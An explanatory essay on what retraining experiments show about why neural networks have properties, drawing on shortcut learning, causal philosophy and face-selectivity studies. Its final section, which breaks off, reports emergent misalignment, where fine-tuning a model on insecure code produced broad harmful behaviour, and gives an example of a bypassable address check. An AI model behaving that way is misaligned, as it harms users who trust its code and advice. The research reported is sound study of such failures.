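# What retraining experiments show about why a neural network has a property

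## What a retraining experiment compares

Researchers use retraining experiments to find out why a neural network has some property. They change one part of the network's training, train again, and check whether the property remains. Suppose they remove a certain kind of photograph from the training set, and the retrained network no longer has an odd habit. This suggests that the photographs caused the habit, but "caused" can mean several things here, and one experiment seldom supports all of them.

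Much research on finished models studies why a model gave a particular answer to a particular input. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that a science of AI should instead investigate why the model developed the behaviour at all. One approach they describe is to vary the training conditions between runs. Their examples include work by Qin and colleagues, who trained models on text of varying grammatical complexity and found that the mix determined whether a model learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts.

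### The parts of a network and its training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, called its *weight*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm runs examples, called the *training data*, through the network and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes.

Designers also choose three other ingredients. The *objective* is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as a score for how closely the network's labels match the correct ones. The *learning rule* determines which weights change after a mistake, in which direction and by how much. The *architecture* is the arrangement of the units and their connections. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review of networks that process images, treats these three as the central components that designers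 specify. Most leading general-purpose models use the transformer architecture, which has a mechanism for picking out the parts of the input that matter most.

Training also involves chance. The weights usually start at random values, and the training program shuffles the examples. A computer generates these random choices from a number called the *seed*, so the same seed gives the same starting weights and the same shuffle.

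Developers train large models in stages. Pre-training exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. *Fine-tuning* continues from the pre-trained weights on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. Both stages change the weights. A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called *in-context learning*. For example, given three English words with their French translations, it may translate a fourth. Rewriting a prompt is therefore not a retraining experiment, though researchers can retrain models to find out where the ability to learn from prompts comes from.

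### Factor, property, background, seed

Suppose a team has trained an image classifier to name the animal in a photograph. It does well until someone tests it on photographs of cows on a beach. Nearly all the cows in the training data stood on grass, so the team suspects that the network has learned to recognise grass instead of cows. The numbers below are invented, but the failure is known. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that misclassify cows on beaches, and explains that detecting grass works when most of the training cows stand on grassland.

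To test the suspicion, the team replaces every photograph that contains grass with one of the same kind of animal on other ground, then trains again. This is a *retraining contrast*, a comparison between networks trained with and without some factor while the rest of the setup stays as fixed as possible. The *training factor* is what the team changes, here the grass in the photographs. The *property* is the feature of the trained network to be explained, here its reliance on grass. The *background conditions* are everything the team keeps the same, including the architecture, the objective, the learning rule, the length of training, and the number of photographs of each animal.

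To compare reliance on grass, the team must first express it as a number. They might use the grass gap, which is the network's accuracy on cows standing on grass minus its accuracy on cows standing elsewhere. *Noise or Signal* (2020) used a similar measure on real classifiers, the difference in accuracy between test images whose backgrounds fit the object and test images with random backgrounds. It also trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these reached about 40 to 50 per cent accuracy on ordinary images, where guessing would have given 11 per cent. Backgrounds therefore carry enough information to classify images better than guessing, but the gap is still needed to tell whether a network trained on whole photographs uses that information.

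The outcome of a run can now be written as Y(f, b, s): the property as a function of the factor setting f, the background conditions b and the seed s. In the example Y is the grass gap in percentage points, with f = 1 for the original photographs and f = 0 for the ones without grass. For a single seed, the effect of the factor is

Y(1, b, s) − Y(0, b, s).

The notation is close to that of *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), a paper on predicting how a model would behave if its training data were different. *MAGIC* describes a learning algorithm that turns a dataset into weights, followed by a measurement that turns the weights into a number. That learning algorithm includes everything about training except the data. Y(f, b, s) lists the background and the seed as separate arguments because much of what follows depends on them.

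Say the team runs both versions with five seeds:

| Seed | Grass gap with grass, Y(1, b, s) | Grass gap without grass, Y(0, b, s) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 6 | 32 |
| 2 | 31 | 3 | 28 |
| 3 | 42 | 9 | 33 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 35 | 2 | 33 |
| Mean | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The team varies f, fixes b and averages over s, because the seed can change the outcome a great deal. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) split a retrained network's outcome into an expected value, which depends on the data, and noise from the random choices in training. They compared the variance from changing the seed with the variance from swapping one random portion of the training data for another. The seed variance was 3.43 times the data variance for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny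 photographs. For two language models, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. Averaging over five seeds, which is common practice, divides the seed variance by five and lowers the image classifier's ratio to about 0.69. That is still a lot of noise, but removing all the grass from a training set is a much more drastic change than swapping random portions of it, so its effect should be easier to see.

Averaging over seeds is also a choice about what to explain. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise. Sometimes those peculiarities are the interesting part. Suppose one dataset gives a grass gap of 30 on every seed, and another gives 60 on half the seeds and 0 on the rest. Both average 30, but no network trained on the second dataset has a gap near 30. For this reason, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues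 (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting how the whole distribution of outcomes over runs depends on the dataset. They identify training examples that change the distribution drastically without necessarily moving its mean. In the cow table, the fourth seed deserves the most attention because its network saw as much grass as the others but barely relied on it.

### Running both arms

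A doctor who treats a patient can't go back and withhold the treatment to see whether the patient would have recovered anyway. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* (Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with depression, where about a third of untreated cases remit within six months. Clinical trials address the problem by assigning treatment at random and comparing groups. This gives the average effect over many patients, but the effect on any one of them remains unknown.

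Someone experimenting on a network has an advantage over someone studying a patient, because they can run both arms of the comparison on nearly the same individual. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, defines a counterfactual by a three-step procedure: adjust the random influences to fit what actually happened, change the one thing in question, and run the changed system forward with those same random influences. The first step takes a lot of guesswork for a patient, but for a training run it can be a matter of looking up the seed, if somebody recorded it and the software and chips repeat their arithmetic exactly.

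A network retrained with the same seed on a changed set of photographs is only nearly the same individual, because the seed fixes the order of the photographs but not the photographs themselves. Removing an image can also shift every later image to a different place in the order. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, trained 385 image generators, one on a full set of 384 pictures and one for each way of leaving a single picture out. All had the same initial weights and received the same batches in the same order, with an all-black image replacing the missing picture so that the others kept their places.

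Cost also limits retraining experiments. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and few people will pay that twice to learn about a single factor. Researchers can instead compare smaller models or change only the fine-tuning stage. If only one run exists, they have to estimate what would have happened without the factor they are studying. For example, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) examines how much better a model does on a passage because it trained on that passage. The data include the model's performance after that training, but its performance without it has to be estimated, and the paper estimates only average effects over many passages.

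Other researchers estimate the missing arm by calculation. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random 1 per cent portions of an image classifier's training data, their method's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the results of actual retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They achieved this by holding the initial weights and data order fixed, so the predictions concern a specific model rather than the learning algorithm, which an average over seeds would describe. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends separating the quantity one wants from the method used to estimate it, since some practical calculations track something other than the result of leaving an example out and retraining.

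### Retraining a network and disabling part of it

Retraining is easy to confuse with *ablation*, in which researchers switch off a component of a finished network. Suppose the team finds a group of units in the cow classifier that respond to green, grassy texture. It sets their output to zero without changing any weights, and the grass gap shrinks from 38 points to 7. This shows that the network uses those units to answer "cow", but it doesn't explain why the network has them. The units might have developed because of the cow photographs, or because of photographs of sheep and horses, or the network might have started from the weights of an older model that already had them.

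The retraining contrast is evidence about how the property arose. It shows that grass in the photographs affected the gap, but not which units the reliance on grass runs through. Ablation has the opposite limitation, because it only tests how the trained network works now.

The word "ablation" is ambiguous, however, because many machine-learning papers use "ablation study" to mean dropping an ingredient of the training and training again, which is a retraining contrast. Dai and Gifford's method falls between disabling components and retraining. They trained the members of an ensemble on different, overlapping portions of the data, so that switching off every member that had seen a given picture removes that picture's influence without retraining. Disabling components here does show how training data affected the output, because the designers chose in advance which data each component would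 see. To compare this method with retraining, they checked whether the eight training pictures with the most influence on a generated image overlapped with the eight that looked most like it. They did for 272 of 1,024 images under ablation and 283 under retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The methods behave similarly by that measure, but they may not pick out the same pictures. Ablation can't replace retraining in this way in an ordinary network, where all the data shape all the weights.

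### Five claims

When the grass gap falls from 30 points to 5, people may report the result in any of these ways:

1. The change made a difference here: with this setup and these seeds, networks relied on grass less, on average, when the training photographs had none.
2. Grass in the photographs is necessary for the reliance, which does not arise without it under the stated background conditions.
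3. Grass in the photographs is sufficient, in that its presence brings the reliance about under the stated background conditions.
4. The grass works through a named mechanism, such as a group of texture-detecting units that feed the answer "cow".
5. This model, the one that failed at the seaside, relies on grass because of the grass in its training photographs.

The claims run roughly from weak to strong, ordered by how much a person needs to know beyond the contrast itself. A later claim does not always imply the earlier ones, since a factor can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse.

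The table directly supports the first claim. Whether it supports the second depends on whether the 9-point gap that remained on the third seed counts as reliance on grass. The fourth seed is a counterexample to the third claim, at least if "sufficient" means sufficient every time. The table provides no evidence for or against the fourth claim, because the team measured only what the networks got right and wrong and did not examine their internals. For the fifth claim, the mean effect of 25 points matches none of the five runs. If the classifier that failed at the seaside came from seed 1, the most relevant figure is the 32 points on that row, but that figure compares it with a second network trained on other photographs.

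## What removing or adding a training factor shows about necessity and sufficiency

If grass in the training photographs is necessary for a network to rely on grass, then no network trained without it will rely on grass, including the ones nobody has trained. A claim that it is sufficient is just as general. A retraining experiment covers only a few runs, which may be enough to refute such a claim but can't establish it beyond the setups tested.

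### Conditions in logic and conditions in training

In logic, P is sufficient for Q if Q holds whenever P does, and Q is necessary for P if P never holds without Q. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay gives the example of bachelors in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study*, an essay for The Transmitter. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor but not sufficient, because a bachelor must also be an adult man. If Q is necessary for P, then P is sufficient for Q, so being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried.

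This symmetry creates a problem when the conditions are causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a locked front door. Opening it without force requires the key, so anyone who finds it open and undamaged can infer that somebody used the key. But using the key explains why the door is open, not the other way around. Similarly, if grass in the photographs were necessary for a large grass gap, a large gap would be sufficient grounds for inferring that the network had trained on grass, but it would not explain why the grass was there. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* distinguishes reasons for thinking that something is so from reasons why it is so, and researchers use retraining experiments to look for the second kind.

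For training, then, the definitions need a direction, from the factor to the property. They also need a stated range of background conditions and a threshold above which the property counts as present. Call the range R. In the notation Y(f, b, s), where f is the factor setting, b the background and s the seed:

- A factor is necessary across R if Y(0, b, s) stays below the threshold for every background b in R and every seed s.
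- A factor is sufficient across R if Y(1, b, s) is above the threshold for every b in R and every s.

A *removal run* takes the factor out of a setup that produces the property. An *addition run* puts the factor into a setup that lacks both the factor and the property. With the same background and seed, the two runs make the same comparison. The cow classifier trained on seed 1 had a grass gap of 38 points with grass and 6 without, whether the team describes the change as removing grass or adding it. The runs give separate information only when they use different backgrounds. For example, the team could remove the grass from its original photographs and also add grass to studio portraits of animals.

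| | Property appears | Property does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Run without the factor | Refutes necessity across R | Supports necessity in this setup |
| Run with the factor | Supports sufficiency in this setup | Refutes sufficiency across R |

Suppose the team counts any gap above 10 points as reliance on grass. All five of its grass-free networks fall below that, which fits the claim that grass is necessary. But if 45 per cent of all seeds gave a grass-free network that relied on grass anyway, the chance of seeing none of them in five runs would be 0.55 to the fifth power, or about 5 per cent. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the five runs rule out only exception rates above about 45 per cent. To rule out rates of 5 per cent or more, the team would need 59 runs without an exception, and even those would not show whether the result holds for other architectures or other photographs.

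One counterexample is enough to refute sufficiency, and the network trained on seed 4 is one. The team can no longer claim that grass always produces the reliance, though it could claim that grass usually does, which treats sufficiency as a probability.

A network that relies on grass after training on data meant to exclude it refutes necessity only if the team actually removed the grass. A few hundred overlooked photographs of lawns could invalidate the result. The result also depends on the threshold for reliance, which the team should choose before looking at the gaps.

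### The dispute in biology

Biologists run the same tests on genes and brain cells. They disable a gene to see whether some process stops, or activate it to see whether the process starts, and they often call a gene that passes both tests "necessary and sufficient". Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, object that this misapplies logic, and prefer "indispensable and inducing". In one of their examples, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, so every square has those features and every polygon with them is a square. Experiments on a gene don't establish anything so exact, because other genes may be able to start the same process.

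Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that biologists use these words as shorthand for experimental results, not as definitions. "Necessary" refers to the result of a loss-of-function experiment, in which a process fails to occur without the gene. "Sufficient" refers to the result of a gain-of-function experiment, in which extra activity of the gene makes the process happen too much, or at a time or place where it normally doesn't. A gene may be sufficient but not necessary if another gene can also drive the process, and necessary but not sufficient if the process needs several genes together.

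Anderson and Sternberg make the stronger case about the word "and", since a biologist can write "gene a is necessary" and "gene a is sufficient" in separate sentences. Their defence of "sufficient" is harder to apply to neural networks. The Yoshiharas complain that the word suggests nothing else is required, and Anderson and Sternberg answer that no biologist expects a gene floating in a test tube of water to do anything. That answer works because biologists share a rough idea of what a living fruit fly contains, but there is no standard neural network. Someone who reads "These documents are sufficient for the habit" can't tell what architecture, other data and earlier stages of training were involved, any of which might matter. Lindsay sees a similar problem in neuroscience, where a slightly different experimental setup can lead another researcher to the opposite conclusion. "Inducing" is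 slightly better because it doesn't suggest that the factor works alone, but it also leaves out the background conditions.

Another of the Yoshiharas' points applies almost unchanged to training data. Experimenters often silence a whole population of neurons to stop a behaviour and stimulate the same population to start it. Different neurons within the population could be responsible for each result. Anderson and Sternberg accept this, and suggest saying that the neurons are necessary and sufficient "as a population". Similarly, suppose that removing 10,000 documents from one training set eliminates a habit, and adding them to another produces it. One thousand of those documents might account for the loss and a different thousand for the gain.

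The Yoshiharas also argue that a factor can be necessary in a trivial way. Disabling the neurons that move an animal's legs might make it less aggressive only because it has become less energetic. Anderson and Sternberg address this by distinguishing permissive causes from instructive ones. Petrol is permissive, since a car won't run without it, but a full tank makes the car no faster than half a tank. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Much of any training setup is permissive. Cancelling the training would eliminate every learned property, but it wouldn't explain why the network has one property rather than another. To find out whether grass is instructive, the team could vary the share of cows standing on it from 10 to 90 per cent and see whether the gap grows.

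Both sides agree that when removing a factor has no effect, this is weak evidence that the factor doesn't matter. Other genes may compensate for a missing one. Other brain circuits can compensate during the days or weeks an animal takes to recover from surgery, and temporary silencing sometimes reveals an effect that permanent damage does not. Retraining allows even more compensation, because the network learns from scratch on the remaining data. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* rightly says that if a behaviour survives without a brain area, the area is dispensable under the conditions tested but may still be important under others.

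Removing a factor also doesn't show what adding more of it would do. *On Fallacies in Neuroscience* (Bernard, 2020) describes a paper that called a protein "neuroprotective" because more cells died after a brain injury when researchers had removed the gene for it. To show that the protein could serve as a treatment, the researchers would have had to add more of it and find that fewer cells died. Similarly, if a language model makes more arithmetic mistakes when trained without textbooks, doubling the original number of textbooks wouldn't necessarily reduce the mistakes.

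Even a factor that passes both tests may not explain the difference that prompted the question. *When Observation Beats Experiment* describes hypothetical purple rats whose colour comes from a pigment made out of two chemicals, X and Y. To use invented numbers, suppose the amount of pigment is X times Y, and a coat turns purple when that amount exceeds 10. Both purple and ordinary rats have X = 2, but purple rats have Y = 6 and ordinary rats have Y = 2, so their pigment amounts are 12 and 4. X passes both tests, because blocking it in purple rats removes their colour and raising it to 6 in ordinary rats turns them purple. But the strains differ in colour because the purple rats have more Y. Similarly, a class of documents could pass both tests even if two companies used equal amounts of it and only one company's model has the habit.

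### Mackie's INUS condition

Causes usually work only in combination, and *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives an exact account of such causes. Suppose that experts blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a factor an *INUS condition*: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

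In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P if there are some X and some Y such that "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. X stands for whatever A needs alongside it, and Y for all the other ways of bringing P about. Mackie stresses that people can know that A is an INUS condition without being able to say exactly what X and Y are. Researchers are usually in that position after a retraining experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a similar scheme became the foundation for epidemiologists' "sufficient cause" model of disease.

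Here is a version of the cow classifier in this form. Ignore the seeds, and suppose that a network relies on grass exactly when "(A and B) or C" is true, where:

- A: the cows in the training photographs stand on grass.
- B: the other animals stand on other ground, so that grass sets the cows apart.
- C: the team starts from the weights of an older classifier that already relied on grass, and the new training doesn't undo this.

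A is an INUS condition here, and B plays the part of X. The result of removing A depends on the other two:

| B holds | C holds | With A | Without A | Result of removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Relies on grass | Does not | Abolishes the reliance |
| Yes | Yes | Relies on grass | Relies on grass | No change |
| No | No | Does not | Does not | No change |
| No | Yes | Relies on grass | Relies on grass | No change |

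When C is absent and B holds, removing A abolishes the reliance on grass. Cows on grass still aren't necessary in general, because a network that starts from the older weights relies on grass without them. When C is present, removing A makes no difference, but A may still matter, since A and B together would have been enough if B holds. Removing A doesn't distinguish this case from the one where B fails and A contributes nothing, because the networks behave identically in both.

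The result of adding A also depends on the other training conditions. With B present and C absent, adding A produces the reliance, so A looks sufficient. But if the sheep and horses stand on grass too, adding A has no effect.

Mackie makes such verdicts precise by treating a causal claim as relative to a *causal field*, the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. "What causes influenza?" may be about human beings in general or only about people exposed to the virus. Exposure can answer the first question but not the second, because everyone in the second group shares it. The background conditions of a retraining contrast also define a causal field. If a team studies only setups in which the other animals stand on other ground and training starts from random weights, then B always holds, C never does, and cows on grass are both necessary and sufficient within that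 field, though they are neither in a wider one.

Mackie suggests that a claim about one particular fire, such as "the short circuit caused this fire", implies more than the formula does. It also implies that the short circuit occurred, that the conditions it needed were in place, and that no other sufficient condition was present. In the table, only a network with A and B but not C meets all three requirements. Mackie thinks that people are unsure which event to call the cause if lightning strikes a barn just as a tramp drops a lit cigarette in the straw. A network with A, B and C raises the same difficulty about backup causes.

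### Networks trained without faces

Real studies of necessity are rarely as clear-cut, as research on face recognition shows. Primate brains have regions that respond more to faces than to other things, and neuroscientists disagree about whether these regions need experience of faces to develop. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and reported the results in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*. The later review *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* explains that the keepers wore masks and dividers hid the other monkeys. After a year the monkeys had regions for hands, bodies and scenes but none for faces. However, *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports face-selective responses in people blind from birth, who were scanned while they felt 3D-printed faces. The findings conflict less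 than the titles suggest, because the studies involved different species and people who have never seen a face may still know faces by touch.

Experiments on monkeys or people can't show what happens without any inherited disposition towards faces. A neural network has no genes, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed faces from the training data of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. They started with about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection. Software flagged pictures with faces, then two people checked the rest and removed any picture that either thought contained a human or other primate face, including cartoons and sculptures. The researchers also dropped categories with fewer than 640 pictures left. They trained the network on the remaining 662,619 photographs in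 736 categories and compared it with an AlexNet already trained on ordinary ImageNet.

Xu and colleagues looked for face-selective channels in the last of the network's five convolutional layers. A *channel* is a filter that the network applies at every position in the picture, and it counted as face-selective if faces excited it significantly more than any of 204 other kinds of object did. The ordinary network had four such channels and the face-deprived network had two. Five more deprived networks each had one or two. Assuming the screening worked, this refutes the claim that a network must train on faces to develop face-selective channels. The refutation doesn't depend on the comparison with the ordinary network, because finding the property in a network trained without a factor is enough to show that the factor isn't necessary.

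The face channels in the first deprived network were much less selective than those in the ordinary network. Xu and colleagues measured selectivity by dividing each channel's response to faces by its strongest response to any other kind of object. This ratio averaged 3.63 in the ordinary network, with a range from 1.43 to 6.66. In the deprived network it averaged 1.29 across two channels, with a range from 1.22 to 1.36. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference for faces, so the average preference was 0.29 in the deprived network and 2.63 in the ordinary one, or about 11 per cent as large.

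Xu and colleagues also tested the networks on face tasks, after putting a new classifier on top of each network's convolutional layers and training it on labelled pictures that included faces. The deprived network recognised faces as faces 86.5 per cent of the time, against 93.9 per cent for the ordinary one. It was slightly better at telling 133 people apart, with 69.3 per cent against 65.9. Because the new classifiers had been trained on many faces, these results show that features learned from other objects can support face recognition once a classifier has learned to use them, not that a system can recognise faces without having seen any.

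A related experiment trained networks to predict the activity of brain regions that respond to faces or bodies. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that the models kept their preferred category when the training pictures contained no faces or bodies, though the median score for that preference fell. The removal was incomplete, because the models learned to match the responses of brains that had seen faces.

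In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) tested whether face-selective units need any training by examining 100 AlexNets with random weights. They counted each position in a channel as a separate unit and compared responses to faces with responses to hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth convolutional layer were face-selective. These units also preferred faces in four sets of pictures that had not been used to select them. If these results are right, random weights in this architecture are sufficient for some face selectivity.

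The finding that untrained networks contain face-selective units may not hold for other architectures. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* describes the same kind of search in an untrained ResNet-50, a deeper network. The search found candidate face units, but their preference for faces disappeared on new pictures. Units with a reliable preference appeared only after training, which used no category labels.

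Baek and colleagues also trained AlexNets on three sets of photographs: 500 ImageNet classes with no recognisable faces, the original 1,000 classes, and those 1,000 plus a class of faces. They measured selectivity with an index, the difference between a unit's average response to faces and to other things, divided by a measure of how much its responses vary:

FSI = (mean response to faces − mean response to non-faces) / √((σ²_face + σ²_non-face) / 2)

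Here σ² is the variance of the responses. Compared with untrained networks, the index fell after training without faces (effect size 0.68) and after training on the original ImageNet (0.82), which has many faces in its pictures but no category for them. It rose only when the network had to learn "face" as an added category (0.26). On this effect size scale, 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation.

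So having faces in the photographs was not sufficient to make the units more selective than they were in the untrained networks. The added class brought in more pictures of faces as well as a label for them. Baek and colleagues took those pictures from the images they used elsewhere in the study, so familiarity may account for some of the rise in selectivity. The pool of face-selective units numbered 4,267 in the untrained networks, 2,452 after training without faces, 3,561 after ordinary ImageNet training and 3,585 with the added class. Training on labelled faces therefore left fewer face-selective units than no training did, but they were more selective on average.

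Results also differ on the inversion effect, a weaker response to upside-down faces that many researchers regard as a sign of specialised face processing. Xu and colleagues found it in the face channels of their ordinary network but not in those of the deprived one. This suggests exposure to faces is necessary for the effect, but Baek and colleagues found it in untrained networks. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) reports that it also appeared when the first stage of training excluded animal pictures. That exclusion was narrower than Xu and colleagues', and the networks' final layer was trained on faces.

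The answer to "are faces necessary?" therefore depends on the property:

| Property | Evidence from networks trained without faces, or not trained | Are faces in training necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one face-selective channel | Xu and colleagues found one or two in each of six deprived networks | No |
| A selectivity ratio above 1.4 | The channels of the first deprived network reached 1.36 at most; all four in the ordinary network exceeded 1.4 | Yes, in that comparison |
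| Features that help tell people apart | The deprived network scored 69.3 per cent, the ordinary one 65.9 | No |
| An inversion effect | Absent in Xu's deprived network, present in Baek's untrained ones | Not in general |

The conclusion in the second row is the least certain, because it depends on the comparison between the two networks. The ordinary AlexNet had trained on nearly twice as many photographs and on 264 more categories, and either difference might have made its channels more selective. A fairer comparison would use an AlexNet trained on 662,619 photographs from the same 736 categories, chosen without regard to whether they contain faces, with both versions trained from several random seeds.

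## When one change to training changes many things

A *compound intervention* is a change to training that alters several possible causes at once. Philosophers call such changes "fat-handed". For example, when Xu and colleagues removed faces from AlexNet's training data, they also reduced the number of photographs and categories.

The philosopher James Woodward has set out what an experimenter would have to do to avoid this. Let X be the factor under study, Y the property and I the experimenter's action. In Woodward's account, I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

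1. I causes X to take its value.
2. I overrides whatever else would normally determine X.
3. I affects Y only through X, if at all.
4. I is not correlated with other causes of Y that bypass X.

A team that retrains a network can usually meet the first two conditions, because it decides what goes into the training data. It can meet the fourth by running both arms with the same seeds. Compound interventions violate the third, because they also affect the property by other routes. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* cites Woodward among those whose work motivates a strict rule that researchers should treat X as a cause of Y only if well-defined interventions on X are available.

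### What else changes when documents disappear

Suppose a team wants to know whether computer code in the training data helps a language model solve logic puzzles. The training set has 10 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and 2 billion of them are code. The model updates its weights after every million tokens, so one pass through the data makes 10,000 updates. These numbers are invented, but deleting the code would have side effects in any real training set:

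- The amount of data falls to 8 billion tokens.
- One pass now makes only 8,000 updates.
- Symbols and words that occur mainly in code, such as curly brackets, become rare, so the model learns little about them.
- If code files are longer than other documents, the model gets less practice at connecting distant passages.
- The topic mix shifts. News articles that made up 20 per cent of the data now make up 25 per cent.

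The team can correct some of these side effects, but the corrections have side effects of their own. It can get back to 10,000 updates by going through the remaining text 1.25 times, but then the model trains on some documents twice. It can fill the gap with 2 billion tokens of new text, but then the model also learns from the new text. Part of the difficulty is that the total is the code plus everything else, so the team can't remove the code without changing either the total or everything else.

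"Remove the code" therefore describes several different experiments. Say the original model solves 60 per cent of the puzzles, and the team tries four versions of the removal:

| Version | What the team does | Puzzles solved | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Deletes the code and makes 8,000 updates | 52% | −8 |
| v2 | Deletes the code and repeats other text to reach 10,000 updates | 55% | −5 |
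| v3 | Replaces the code with new news articles | 57% | −3 |
| v4 | Replaces the code with worked solutions to mathematics problems | 61% | +1 |

The outcome without the factor, Y(0, b, s), now also depends on the version v, so the team has to write it as Y(0, v, b, s). The effect of having code is

Y(1, b, s) − Y(0, v, b, s).

This is 8 points for v1 and −1 for v4. Averaging over versions doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the average depends on how common each version is. With equal weights, having code adds 3.75 points. If nine teams in ten use v1 and the tenth uses v4, it adds 7.1.

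### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists have had the same argument about body weight. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman questioned whether studies of obesity and mortality estimate any well-defined effect. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To say that obesity shortens life is to compare how long the same people would live at different values of body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height.
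2. The comparison makes sense only if each BMI value corresponds to one outcome for each person. This is part of a condition called *consistency*, which says that the outcome of people who actually had some exposure is the outcome they would have if somebody assigned them that exposure.
3. People can reach the same BMI in different ways, such as diet or exercise, and the way they do it may affect how long they live.
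4. Observational studies record BMI without specifying which ways of changing it they are comparing.
5. These studies therefore violate consistency, and "the effect of obesity on mortality" has no definite meaning until somebody names an intervention.

*Paper 1* (Jones, 2024), a reading-group summary of the argument, lists two more conditions for causal claims. Exchangeability means that the groups would have had the same outcomes under the same treatment, and positivity means that every kind of person has some chance of receiving each treatment. Both are hard to ensure in a study of body weight but easy in a retraining experiment, where the team decides which runs get the code. But this control doesn't make the four versions of "no code" equivalent.

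The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) that Hernán and Taubman confuse a state with the means of bringing it about. The expression P(death | do(obesity = x)) is the probability of death if a hypothetical, minimal intervention set obesity to x and changed nothing else except what obesity affects. Diet and exercise have side effects, so they are imperfect ways of estimating this probability, but the probability doesn't depend on them. In an earlier version of the reply, on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), Pearl compares Hernán and Taubman's position to denying that stars move because telescopes are imperfect.

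Pearl gives air pressure as an example. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas, but tyre pressure still affects how bumpy a ride feels. In his smoking example, researchers may be able to vary only cigarette advertising, but they want to know the effect of smoking itself, because that knowledge also applies in other countries and to other policies. Pearl accepts that people can define a separate effect for each way of changing a variable. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had objected that policymakers need these separate effects, because real policies change many things at once. Pearl replied that causal models can also predict the effects of interventions that change many things, provided the model describes everything the intervention changes.

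By Hernán and Taubman's reasoning, "the effect of code in the training data" would have no single value. The team should report the specific change it made and the result, for example that replacing 2 billion tokens of code with news articles lowered the puzzle score by 3 points.

For Pearl, the effect has a definite value once somebody specifies a causal model, but that value depends on which variables the model contains. If the variables are the number of code tokens and the number of other tokens, the minimal intervention sets the first to zero and leaves the second unchanged, as in v1. This shrinks the training set, so the effect of code includes the effect of losing those updates. If the variables are instead the total number of tokens and the share that is code, the minimal intervention sets the share to zero and keeps the total fixed, so other text has to replace the code, as in v3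 and v4. Pearl's reply shows that an effect can be well defined even when we can't intervene precisely, but it doesn't settle which of these effects people mean by "the effect of code".

Hernán and Taubman's view is more useful for reporting a retraining experiment, because a reader who knows only that the team "removed code" can't predict what another removal would do. Pearl's view better describes what researchers usually want to know. They may suspect, for example, that code helps because it contains long chains of steps that depend on one another. Worked mathematics has such chains too, so the lack of any decline in v4 would fit that suspicion but not prove it.

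### Emergent misalignment and its controls

*Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the behaviour must occur outside the subject of the fine-tuning and must not result merely from a loss of ability. A model trained to give bad medical advice doesn't count as emergently misaligned just because it gives more bad medical advice.

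Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and no warning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces one of these examples, in which the user asks for a program that fetches alerts only from approved web addresses. The code in the answer checks only how an address begins, so an attacker could get past the check with a longer address that starts the right way.

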